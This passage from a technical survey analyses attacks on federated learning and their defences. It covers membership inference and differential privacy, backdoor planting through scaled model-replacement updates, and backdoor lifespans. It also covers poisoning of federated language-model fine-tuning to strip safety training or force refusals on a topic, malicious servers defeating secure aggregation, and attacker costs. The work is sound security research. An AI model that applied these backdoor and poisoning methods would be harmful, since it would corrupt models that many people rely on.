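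They also found that when only some clients defended themselves, the defence made the protected clients' records harder to distinguish from records outside the network, but easier to distinguish from those of unprotected clients. Bai's team proposes that the protected clients coordinate, each training on different classes and adding noise that cancels out across the group.

### Differential privacy

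Differential privacy can protect training data both during training and after release. It limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) describes membership inference in the same terms, as telling from a client's update which of two such datasets the client used. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

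Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the results are almost equally likely with or without the record. δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

This means that a membership inference attacker's true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. The table shows this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | Most members an attacker can catch |
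|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Nearly all |

The limit holds for every possible attack. To rule out FedMIA's 67% result, the guarantee would have to cover the updates the server receives, with an ε below about 6.5.

In federated learning, the usual method is to clip each update and add enough random noise to hide what any one client contributed. If M includes every model the server broadcasts, the guarantee covers all of them together, as well as the finished model. The guarantee still holds after release, because nothing an attacker later calculates from these models can weaken it.

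Where the noise is added determines who can still see the original updates. If the server adds it after combining the updates, other clients and users see only noisy models, but the server has already seen the originals. If each client adds its own noise, the updates are protected from the server too, but the average is much less accurate. Suppose hiding one client's contribution requires noise with a standard deviation of 5, and 1,000 clients take part. If the server adds this noise once to the sum, the average is off by about 0.005. If every client adds it separately, the average is off by about 0.16, over 30 times as much.

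Even when noise is added to the whole update, data can still leak inside the client's device. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes leakage at the server, at the client and from the gradients of individual examples during local training. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021) tested two differentially private designs against three such types of leakage. One reduced all three, while the other remained vulnerable to one of them.

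The main drawback is lower accuracy. According to the supplement to *FedMIA*, adding more noise at the level of whole clients improves privacy but makes the model worse. Networks with few clients are affected most. If the server adds the same noise to the sum of only 10 updates, the average is off by 0.5 instead of 0.005. Long training also weakens privacy, because every round reveals a little more. By the simplest calculation, 300 rounds with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but Bai and colleagues still consider it hard to protect every round without making the model much less useful.

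The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε and the unit it protects. In the *Find a Scapegoat* experiment on hospital records, the attack was still 89% accurate against a defence labelled differential privacy. An ε of 1 for single records would have limited accuracy to about 73%, so that defence must have given a weaker guarantee, or none for single records. The unit matters because hiding one record does not hide a person who has hundreds of records on their phone. To protect that person, the guarantee has to cover everything the phone contributes.

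Even a strong differential privacy guarantee leaves some of this section's attacks possible. A customer can still copy the model through queries, although the copy reveals no more about any one record than the original does. Inversion can still show what a class looks like if many people's data contributed to it. For example, if a hospital has hundreds of patients with a rare disease, record-level differential privacy can hide whether one of them was in the training data, but the model may still reveal what they have in common.

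## Backdoors and other attacks that span deployment

Backdoors span deployment because the attacker plants them during training and a trigger activates them after release. A keyboard model with a backdoor might suggest one company's name whenever someone types "my new phone is from", and otherwise work normally.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, distinguish two kinds of trigger. A semantic trigger can occur in ordinary inputs, like the phrase above or a racing stripe on a car. Honest users can set it off, so the attacker doesn't need to act after release. A pixel-pattern trigger is a mark that the attacker has to add to each image after release.

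Both kinds are pre-deployment attacks by the working test. Adding a pixel pattern to an image later is better treated as the last step of the earlier attack than as evasion, because the pattern would not fool an honestly trained model.

A semantic backdoor can take an attacker much less work than evasion. Bagdasaryan's team gives the example of someone who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. An evasion attack would require visible changes to hundreds of billboards. With a backdoor, every car that uses the model would misread the unaltered advertisement.

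### Model replacement

A single client that simply trains on backdoored examples has little effect, because the server averages its update with many honest ones. In model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the client scales up its update so that the backdoor remains after averaging.

The server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/m and adds the result to the current model, f_(t-1). An attacker who wants the next model to be X therefore sends

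U = (m/η)(X − f_(t-1))

The two factors cancel, so the new model is X plus the honest clients' contribution. This contribution is small late in training because honest updates mostly cancel one another.

With m = 10 and η = 0.25, full replacement needs a scaling factor of 40. Suppose a parameter is currently 2 and the attacker wants it to be 5. The attacker sends 40 × 3 = 120, the server multiplies this by 0.025, and the parameter moves by 3, to 5. With a factor of 10, the attacker sends 30 and the parameter moves to 2.75, a quarter of the way. Without scaling, it would only reach 2.075.

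Bagdasaryan's team tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients and a next-word model with about 80,000. Full replacement needed a factor of 100 in both cases because their version of the formula divides by the total number of clients. One malicious client in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. Smaller factors also worked well.

In a longer attack on the next-word model, eight malicious clients achieved 50% accuracy on the backdoor, averaged over 100 rounds. An attack that only poisoned training data required 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

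Clipping is the obvious defence against such large updates. In a test with 1,000 clients per round, the backdoor still worked despite clipping and added noise if the attacker controlled 50 of the clients. Stricter settings stopped it but made the model much worse at its main task. The researchers also produced backdoored updates that several anomaly detectors accepted.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practical systems than a gradual attack, in which several malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds.

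### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest clients usually keep training the model after the attacker has left, and their updates can overwrite the backdoor. If the backdoor is gone by the time the model is released, the attack is a failed pre-deployment attack.

How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on the round in which it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their next-word model for 10,000 rounds and planted the same backdoor at different points. It soon disappeared when planted in the very early rounds, but tended to last a long time when planted after round 1,000. Their explanation is that early updates are large because the model is still learning patterns common to all clients, such as frequent words, while later updates reflect each client's peculiarities and mostly cancel out, so they disturb the backdoor less. Missing data, by contrast, may do more lasting harm early in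 training, since Yan and colleagues found that too little data in the early rounds could permanently lower accuracy.

The choice of trigger also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Backdoors with a common trigger phrase faded sooner, probably because honest clients' data contained the same phrase. Even so, one of the weaker backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds.

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it stays at least 50% accurate after the attacker leaves. Their Neurotoxin attack favours parameters that honest clients rarely change much. They compared it with a standard backdoor on a next-word prediction model with 8,000 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. One of the ten was malicious during the attack, and the server clipped all updates. The table gives lifespans for three sets of triggers.

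| Rounds with an attacker | Standard backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11, 17, 18 | 67, 70, 54 |
| 60 | 18, 25, 63 | 110, 105, 147 |
| 80 | 44, 78, 124 | 197, 123, 235 |
| 100 | 55, 108, 159 | 235, 173, 173 |

Attacking for more rounds could prolong a backdoor as much as using a better method. For two of the three sets of triggers, the standard backdoor lasted longer after 100 rounds of attack than Neurotoxin did after 40.

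Some backdoors lasted much longer. On CIFAR-100, a standard backdoor lasted 943 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 1,723. Backdoors also faded far more slowly in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, than in the smaller next-word model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models.

However, the two language models differed in more than size. The attack on the small one began at round 2,000, when it predicted 17% of words correctly. The attack on GPT-2 began at round 0, but GPT-2 already predicted 29% correctly, so it was not early in its learning. Because Zhang's team used a fixed starting round for each task, their results cannot show how the starting round affects lifespan.

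Attacking a large phone network in this way would take many devices. In the largest of these experiments, one of 100 clients was malicious in each of 150 rounds. The standard backdoor had a lifespan of 56 rounds, and Neurotoxin had a lifespan of 154. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round, so the same share would be 65 malicious phones per round. Since a typical phone took part about twice, the attacker would need more than 4,000 phones to sustain the attack for 150 rounds.

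A backdoor can fade as training continues, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it "may not survive until deployment". One that does survive stays in the released version for as long as people use it, unless someone trains that version further. A backdoor with a lifespan of 17 rounds is probably useless if the attacker leaves 100 rounds before training ends, but it may reach users and stay for months if the attacker leaves five rounds before the end.

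### Two recent defences

In DROP, a 2025 defence by Syros and colleagues, the server first groups clients' models by similarity and sets aside the suspicious group. It then penalises clients that repeatedly land in that group. Finally, it trains a separate copy of the model to imitate the remaining clients' models on synthetic data. The copy learns what those models have in common, which should leave out a backdoor that only a few of them contain.

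Syros's team tested the defence DROP with ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and length of local training, all of which left an undefended model open to backdoors. Seven earlier defences each failed in some of the ten. With DROP, the backdoor worked on an average of 1.93% of inputs with the trigger. DROP also kept the success rates of the Neurotoxin attack below 2%.

The table shows how much the result depends on the data. A fifth of the clients were malicious. Attack success is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model misclassified in the way the attacker wanted.

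| Dataset and clients' data | Accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Accuracy, DROP | Attack success, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 87.6% | 85.5% | 76.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, very different | 86.3% | 94.7% | 69.3% | 88.7% |
| EMNIST, similar | 87.8% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST, very different | 87.3% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, DROP lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points even when it worked. It failed even at the mildest level of difference tested between clients' data, where the attack succeeded 80.6% of the time. A lighter version without the copying stage kept accuracy at 87.5% but missed the stealthiest attack. DROP also needs a few clean examples and access to each client's model, which secure aggregation would hide.

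In *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), the server divides the clients into groups and trains a separate model for each. All the models then vote on each prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so the other models can outvote it.

This makes it possible to guarantee some predictions. Suppose that 15 of 20 models choose the right answer and 4 choose the same wrong one. In the worst case, each malicious client moves one vote from the right answer to the wrong one. With five malicious clients, the right answer would still win by 10 votes to 9, but with six it would lose. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that remain correct in this worst case.

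Nakada's team tested the method with 100 clients, each with 50 images of only two digits. The server used the clients' first updates to infer which had similar data, then built 20 groups that each covered all ten digits. Accuracy was 90% with no malicious clients. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two when the server formed groups at random.

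A single shared model had a certified accuracy of almost zero with one malicious client. This result assumes that a malicious client fully controls its group's model, but actual backdoor attacks using model replacement also succeeded almost every time against the single model with one to three malicious clients. Nakada and colleagues found that CARVY-FL could do worse than random grouping with ten or more malicious clients, because the attacker then held at least half the votes.

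CARVY-FL prevents the backdoor planted during training from doing harm at prediction time, but does not keep it out of the released models. It would also require a phone to store and run 20 models instead of one.

### Backdoors and unsafe behaviour in language models

Organisations can also fine-tune a large language model together, using their own examples of instructions and good answers. They usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train a much smaller set of extra ones, a method called LoRA. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA on a Llama 2 model with about 6.7 billion parameters and trained only 16.8 million extra parameters.

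In the experiments, ten clients trained for 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. The malicious clients' data paired a trigger with an unwanted answer. The table shows how often Llama 2 behaved as the attacker wanted with one of the five backdoor methods.

| Unwanted behaviour | Plain averaging, no trigger | Plain averaging, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
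| Answering harmful requests | 44% | 48% | 1% | 1% |
| Giving negative answers | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing to answer | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The negative answers and refusals depended on the trigger, as they should with a backdoor, but the harmful answers hardly did. The attack that produced harmful answers seems to have removed much of the model's safety training for everyone. This is worse for the public but easier to detect, because an operator could test harmful requests without the trigger before release. All three attacks take place before deployment.

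The defence, FedGraph, compares clients' updates for similarity. It relies on the observation that malicious clients share a goal and send more consistent updates than honest ones. Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that it consistently kept attack success below 10%, but their detailed results include success rates of 21% for harmful answers and 18% for refusals with other backdoor methods on the same model. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds federated language models highly vulnerable to malicious clients, and proposes identifying them from their LoRA updates.

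A backdoor's trigger can be a whole topic. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes malicious clients that train on refusals to discuss a chosen subject, such as lawyers or a political party, until the shared model also refuses to discuss it. After release, anyone who asks about that subject triggers the refusal.

An attacker may not need a malicious client to plant a backdoor. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied honest clients that unknowingly train on public data poisoned with triggers, one of which was the word "Firstly". With ten clients and 10% of the examples poisoned, two 7-billion-parameter models gave the attacker's answer to between 93% and 99.5% of inputs with the trigger. With 2% poisoned, the rate was still over 70%.

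An attacker can act before the federated project exists by posting poisoned examples online and waiting for someone to train on them. This is still a pre-deployment attack because the parameters change during training, even though the harm comes after release.

Zhao and colleagues overstate their results when they call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Two of the three defences they tested, Krum and FreqFed, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both failed when most clients had it, which could easily happen if everyone used the same public dataset.

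They also found that the backdoor's effect on clients' updates rose quickly, peaked and then faded. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples no longer produce much error, and affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. A server that began checking updates late in training could therefore miss a backdoor already in the model.

Honest clients whose data happen to contain toxic text can weaken the shared model's safety training in much the same way as attackers can. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with this problem, which arises before deployment.

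### Poisoning that makes evasion easier

An attacker can poison training so that evasion works better after release. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied malicious clients that undo adversarial training, the main defence against evasion. The clients aim for a model that handles ordinary inputs well but fails on altered ones. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients.

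| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.3% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training | 80.5% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training with one malicious client | 85.0% | 0.4% |

The attack completely removed the protection that adversarial training had given the model. This also raised accuracy on ordinary images, which adversarial training had lowered, so an operator who tested only those images would think the model had improved.

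In this test, the malicious client already had a vulnerable model to substitute for the real one. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, but they showed that a small group of clients could produce such a model during training. The trimmed mean stopped an attack that lasted only one round, but when five or ten clients attacked repeatedly, accuracy on altered images fell to between 1% and 12%. The median mostly worked unless more than half the clients were malicious, though it was less effective when only some clients had enough computing power for adversarial training.

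This strategy combines two attacks, poisoning before deployment and evasion after it, and the harm occurs only at the second stage. The two attackers do not have to know each other, because the poisoned model is vulnerable to evasion in general. A pixel-pattern backdoor, by contrast, is useful only to people who know the pattern.

### A server that sends out different models

In the attacks described so far, every client receives the same model in a round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) considers a malicious server that sends different parameters to different clients to learn one client's update, even though secure aggregation reveals only the sum. Clients compute their updates from the parameters the server sends, so the server can influence those updates, which the protocol assumes it cannot do.

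In the earlier example with masks, suppose the server tries to learn A's update of +0.3. It sends A the real model, and sends B and C altered versions that make their updates zero. A still sends 0.3 + 5 + 2 = 7.3, but B now sends 0 − 5 + 9 = 4 and C sends 0 − 2 − 9 = −11. The masks cancel as designed, so the sum is 0.3, which is A's update. Adding more clients would not hide A's update, because the server could make their updates zero too.

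The server can then try to reconstruct A's data from the update. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous attack that affects only a few of the model's parameters. It tests whether the client's data have a certain property, such as containing a particular record.

The server carries out this privacy attack during training, and the harm is immediate. The released model need not change, because the server can discard the attacked round and continue from the real parameters. The attack therefore does not span deployment.

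*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends checking that all clients have received the same model. Clients could do this by comparing short fingerprints of the parameters, if they can communicate through a channel the server does not control. The check would not suit personalised systems, which give clients different models on purpose.

A server could also send out different models at release, for instance by giving one hospital a backdoored model and all the others the genuine one. For that hospital, this would be a pre-deployment attack, since the server changes the parameters before the hospital receives them. The survey's definitions assume a single aggregate model, which may not be true if the server is dishonest.

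*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes hiding a "privacy backdoor" in a language model to store information about clients' examples during fine-tuning. In theory, it could reconstruct thousands of these examples with a negligible effect on the model's performance. Despite its name, this is another attack on privacy during training. The attacker alters the model, but the harm comes from the leak of clients' data.

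### Tampering with one copy

Malware could replace a phone's keyboard model with a backdoored version a month after release. This is clearly a post-deployment attack, since the attacker acts, the parameters change and the harm occurs all after deployment. But the working test does not cover it, because the attacker neither changes the parameters that the operator will release nor takes them as fixed.

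With a small correction to the test, an attack on a released model counts as post-deployment if it doesn't change the version the operator distributes, even if it changes individual copies.

Tampering with a copy is also technically simpler than planting a backdoor through training. The change does not have to survive averaging or further training by honest clients, so the attacker does not need a factor of 40. But tampering affects only the devices the attacker can reach, while a backdoor in the aggregate model affects everyone who uses it.

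If the attacker alters the file on the operator's download server halfway through a staged rollout, clients that already have the model are unaffected, but those that download it later get the altered version. For those later clients, this is a pre-deployment attack.

A tampered copy does not normally affect the next version of the model, because a phone starts each training round from the parameters the server sends. Malware that can replace the phone's model may also be able to send malicious updates, but that would be a separate, pre-deployment attack on the next version. Robust aggregation could help against those updates but not against the tampering. To detect tampering, the phone could check the model file against the operator's digital signature, although malware with full control of the phone could disable the check.

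### Models that never stop training

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated systems with no final training round, in which clients keep updating the model throughout its deployment. They add that clients may start using a model before it has converged. If each round's model goes straight into use, broadcasting it to clients also releases it.

A malicious update in round t changes the model f_t, which can harm users as soon as they receive it. Even if only minutes separate the attack from the harm, the attack still comes first, so the distinction between pre-deployment and post-deployment attacks still applies to each version of the model. Poisoning in round t is a pre-deployment attack on f_t and on any later version that still contains its effects.

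When a model is in use while it is still being trained, a backdoor's lifespan determines how long users are exposed to it. Google's Japanese keyboard model went through 3,000 rounds of training in 38 days, or about one every 18 minutes. At that speed, a backdoor with a lifespan of 17 rounds would remain effective for about five hours after the attacker left, and one with a lifespan of 70 rounds for about 21 hours. These lifespans come from much smaller experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the scale. The attacker could also plant the backdoor again whenever the server selected one of the attacker's devices, for as long as the model stayed in service.

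## The threat models that follow from the distinction

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and when, and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classifies each attack by its stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In federated learning the attacker's position matters too. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) divides attackers into insiders, meaning the clients and the server, and outsiders, who may intercept, block or change communications or query the model.

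The table uses these headings and adds who suffers the harm.

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Anyone with a way into training | Anyone who can use the model or supply its inputs, including people who took no part in training |
| Position | Client, server, network, or supplier of data or software | Owner of a device with the model, former training client, or customer of a hosted service |
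| Knowledge | From nothing about the model to its parameters in every round | Parameters for anyone who can read a copy, otherwise only outputs |
| What they can alter | Training data, updates, network traffic or training code | Inputs and queries, and any copy they can reach |
| Goal | A model that is worse in general, wrong on one class, backdoored or easier to evade | A wrong prediction, a copy of the model, private information or a slower service |
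| Who suffers | Users of the released model, or the group the attacker chose | People who rely on the prediction, people in the training data, or the model's owner |

NIST also lists control of source code as a separate capability, so the developer of an open-source library could corrupt training without being a client or running the server. Its list includes energy-latency attacks too, in which someone with only query access sends inputs that make the model run unusually slowly or use unusually large amounts of energy.

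Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. This is true when the trigger is a pixel pattern, but a semantic trigger requires control of only the training data because ordinary users set it off. Privacy attacks on model updates require neither kind of control, so they need a separate threat model, usually with the server as the attacker.

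### What a way into training costs

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examines which poisoning attackers a production system is likely to face, covering only untargeted attacks. It classifies attackers by whether they corrupt data or updates, whether they can see the model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. The paper considers two of the eight combinations realistic. In one, the attacker corrupts data once, without seeing the model. In the other, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of them, and adapts the updates.

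They estimate that the first attacker could control up to about 0.1% of clients and the second up to about 0.01%. Earlier work typically assumed 20% to 50%. For a keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

An attacker who wants to alter updates could buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. They would also have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a criminal with this access could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins. That argument is weaker for a government that wants to influence what a keyboard suggests.

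The table shows accuracy with plain averaging, as the paper's introduction reports it. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's detailed results give different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. The model remains usable on either set of figures.

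However, the result for plain averaging depends on how the researchers measured accuracy and on how few clients they selected. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that did well and then collapsed would still score well. In the FEMNIST tests, the server selected 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of the clients were malicious, which is three or four clients, the server would select one about once in 200 rounds. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round. At that scale, 0.01% would put at least one malicious phone in nearly half of all rounds, and with plain averaging a single extreme update can ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that selecting more clients per round made model poisoning worse with plain averaging.

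Their case for robustness is much stronger when the server limits updates. With clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method), the attacks reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point at realistic shares of malicious clients. In most settings, the drop was still below one point when 1% of clients were malicious. Clipping did about as well as the other two and takes far less computation. The researchers also recommend limiting how much data each client can contribute, because data poisoning did the most damage when malicious clients had implausibly large datasets.

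### Hijacked and injected clients

An attacker can get clients by buying or breaking into real devices, or by emulating them. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes hijacked clients, which are real participants under the attacker's control, from injected clients, which the attacker creates. Studies of hijacked clients usually assume that these make up less than 1% of the network, while studies of injected clients assume more than 10%. Injecting many clients takes little hardware because one computer can emulate many phones, but injected clients have no real data to imitate.

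Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker hijacks a few clients and uses their data to make the injected ones more effective. They assumed that a device in a botnet costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app. Hijacking 100 clients would therefore require buying 10,000 devices, while injecting 112 clients would require only 112.

The table shows the highest accuracy that a CIFAR-10 model reached in a network that started with 1,000 clients. About 10% of clients were malicious in each attack.

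| Server's rule | No attack | Injected clients, $112 | One hijacked client, the rest injected, $111 | Hijacked clients, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76% | 49% | 34% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 44% | 29% | 28% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 82% | 48% | 34% |
| Strict clipping | 79% | 53% | 49% | 42% |

Against the median and the trimmed mean, the mixture did almost as much damage as 100 hijacked clients at about 1% of the cost. Multi-Krum nearly always excluded clients that had no real data, so it would have looked safe in a test with only the cheapest attacker, but it did much worse against the mixture.

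The damage also depended on the task. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, 10% injected clients lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, and the cheapest mixture lowered it by 4.7.

These prices apply to a small network whose server accepts any device. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that large applications such as Gboard and Siri have protections against injected clients. Their examples of exposed systems are applications built on insecure platforms, and networks of traffic cameras or Wi-Fi routers. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator already keeps fake accounts out, so the two papers differ mainly in which systems they describe.

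### Whether later work upholds these estimates

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Shejwalkar and colleagues on untargeted attacks against very large networks. In the large simulation by Khan and colleagues, the server selected 50 clients per round, and the 2019 attack on plain averaging had no effect when the attacker controlled a small share of clients. The attack did serious damage at the usual 20%, but an attacker would need to control 60,000 devices to reach that share. Khan and colleagues also note that FLDetector and FedRecover do not suit phone networks, because both need a history of each client's updates and the same phone rarely participates again.

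*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested backdoors with randomly selected clients, data that differed between clients, and unreliable connections, and found that idealised experiments often overstate the risk. Under the more practical conditions, several attacks became weak or erratic on hospital and shopping records, although some still worked well on images and text. In one case a backdoor often succeeded, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, so an operator would have noticed.

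They also show that assuming a fixed number of attackers in every round can require the attacker to control most of the clients. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked. A second calculation is less convincing. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients would have at least one picked in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

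This study does not confirm the 0.01% and 0.1% estimates, because it treats 1% to 10% as practical, which is at least ten times as high, and leaves untargeted attacks out of its main results. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their estimates do not show that backdoors are harmless.

Attacks remain dangerous when a higher share of clients is malicious. *XFED* (2026) reports an untargeted attack on a simulated network of 10,000 clients, with 1% selected in each round. Against one robust rule, the paper's measure of damage rose from 22 with 5% malicious clients to 73 with 20%, at which point the model was nearly unusable. These results are compatible with the earlier findings because even 5% is 500 times the realistic share for model poisoning.

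The advice to use at least a simple defence also still applies. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list, 11 offer no specific defence against poisoning, but 12 support differential privacy. Differential privacy usually involves clipping, so many operators could limit the size of updates without adopting a new aggregation rule.

### A phone keyboard

Suppose 10 million phones train a next-word model over 2,000 rounds, with 5,000 phones in each round, so each phone takes part once on average. The phones send updates, as in Google's older system, and the server clips them. Every phone with the app gets the finished model.

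Under the 0.01% estimate, an attacker could alter the updates of 1,000 of the 10 million phones. At $25 each, the phones would cost $25,000, not including the engineers' pay. The same percentage of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, so a percentage that is realistic for one network may be too low for a smaller one. But on average only one of the 1,000 malicious phones would be selected every two rounds, and clipping would limit its influence on that round to about 1/5,000 of the total. Even with 100,000 malicious phones, or 1%, general damage to the model seems unlikely.

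A backdoor is more plausible, because the attacker only has to change the suggestions after a phrase that few honest people type. It would still take a large operation. In the 2018 experiments, a backdoor survived clipping and noise when 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. Here, 5% would be 500,000 phones, worth $12.5 million. A smaller share might be enough for a rare phrase, but a few dozen phones almost certainly would not be.

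This case depends on whether the server can recognise a real phone. If it accepts emulated ones, an attacker could control 5% of clients by injecting about 526,000, without using any real phones. Checks on the device and the app make that much harder. An employee who can change the app could bypass these checks, but might also be able to control the server, which would require a different threat model.

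If phones upload only training examples, as in Google's current system, a hijacked phone can corrupt data but cannot send an arbitrary model update. If most speakers of a minority language connect through network equipment controlled by one government, that government could damage the model for them by blocking their updates, without hijacking any phones.

After release, anyone can install the app and try to read the model from their own phone, even if they took no part in the training. A competitor could copy the model file, and another attacker could test whether the model has memorised a private message. The strength of the differential privacy guarantee determines how much the second attacker can learn. Evasion matters little for a keyboard, since the person who types the input is usually the one who sees the suggestion. To affect someone else, an attacker would need some control over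 what that person types.

### A diagnostic model from eight hospitals

Suppose eight hospitals train a model to find tumours in scans. All eight take part in each of the 20 training rounds and keep a copy of the finished model. They also let 200 clinics submit scans to a hosted copy, which returns only a diagnosis.

One malicious hospital among eight is 12.5% of the clients, and it takes part in every round. If the server weights hospitals by their number of scans, a hospital with 40% of the scans has 40% of the influence. An attacker in this setting therefore normally has a large share. It is doubtful, though, that a hospital would attack or that someone could take over its systems.

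Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such networks because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an outsider would have to stay inside a hospital's systems for a long time. They instead tested false records from patients or customers, either spread across 50 organisations or concentrated in a few, and found no effect even with plain averaging. In those tests, honest organisations outnumbered the affected ones by far more than they could among eight hospitals.

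The argument about long access is also stronger for general damage than for backdoors. In the 2018 experiments, one malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round. If the server used plain averaging, an intruder who controlled one hospital's training software for a few hours near the end of training might therefore do the same. This makes a backdoor, or damage to one class, the most plausible attack before release. The risk depends on whether anyone can alter what a hospital sends, even once, and whether the server limits that hospital's influence. General damage is less likely to reach patients because eight hospitals will test the model before using it.

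Someone would probably also notice if an attacker blocked a hospital's traffic. If the server waits for all eight hospitals, training stops. The attack is plausible only if the server continues training without the missing hospital, which might be the one that treats a rare cancer.

After release, hospitals and clinics pose different threats, because how each attack can be carried out depends on whether the attacker can read the model's parameters. A hospital technician who can read them could compute a small change to a scan that makes the model report a tumour, perhaps to support a false insurance claim. A clinic can try this only by querying the model or using a substitute model. It could also query the service to copy the model or to test whether a patient's scan was in the training data, although the service reveals less if it returns only a diagnosis rather than a probability.

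### Giving the attacker too many clients

Many papers on defences still assume a share of malicious clients that would be unrealistic for the keyboard. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests its defence in networks of 50 to 150 clients, with 5% to 45% of them malicious, and reports accuracy above 98% when up to 35% are malicious. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes only that malicious clients are a minority, and calls its threat model the standard one for testing robust aggregation.

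This is valid as a worst-case test, since a defence that withstands a given attack from 35% of clients will probably withstand the same attack from 0.1%. But the damage at 35% is not a realistic forecast for a phone network, because in the keyboard example the attacker would have to control 3.5 million phones. An operator who planned for that attacker might choose a rule that lowers accuracy in everyday use, when clipping would have been enough.

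Applying the phone estimates to the hospitals would be just as wrong. No one can control 0.01% of eight hospitals, and a defence that works only below 1% offers no protection against an attacker who controls one of them, which is 12.5%.

### Treating an insider as an outsider

Suppose the hospitals' security team assumes the attacker is a clinic. It limits each clinic to 100 queries a day, trains the model to resist altered scans, then tests it through the hosted service. The query limit doesn't stop the technician, who can run the calculation on the hospital's own copy of the model. The tests could also badly mislead the team. In the 2022 experiments on fake-news detection, adversarial training gave some protection against outsiders and none against participants.

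An attacker who can influence training doesn't necessarily know the model's parameters. Abad and colleagues say that most attacks on federated learning are white-box, and they include data poisoning because the attacker modifies the dataset. But a contractor who mislabels scans for one hospital may never see the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues accordingly assume that their data-poisoning attacker has no access to the model.

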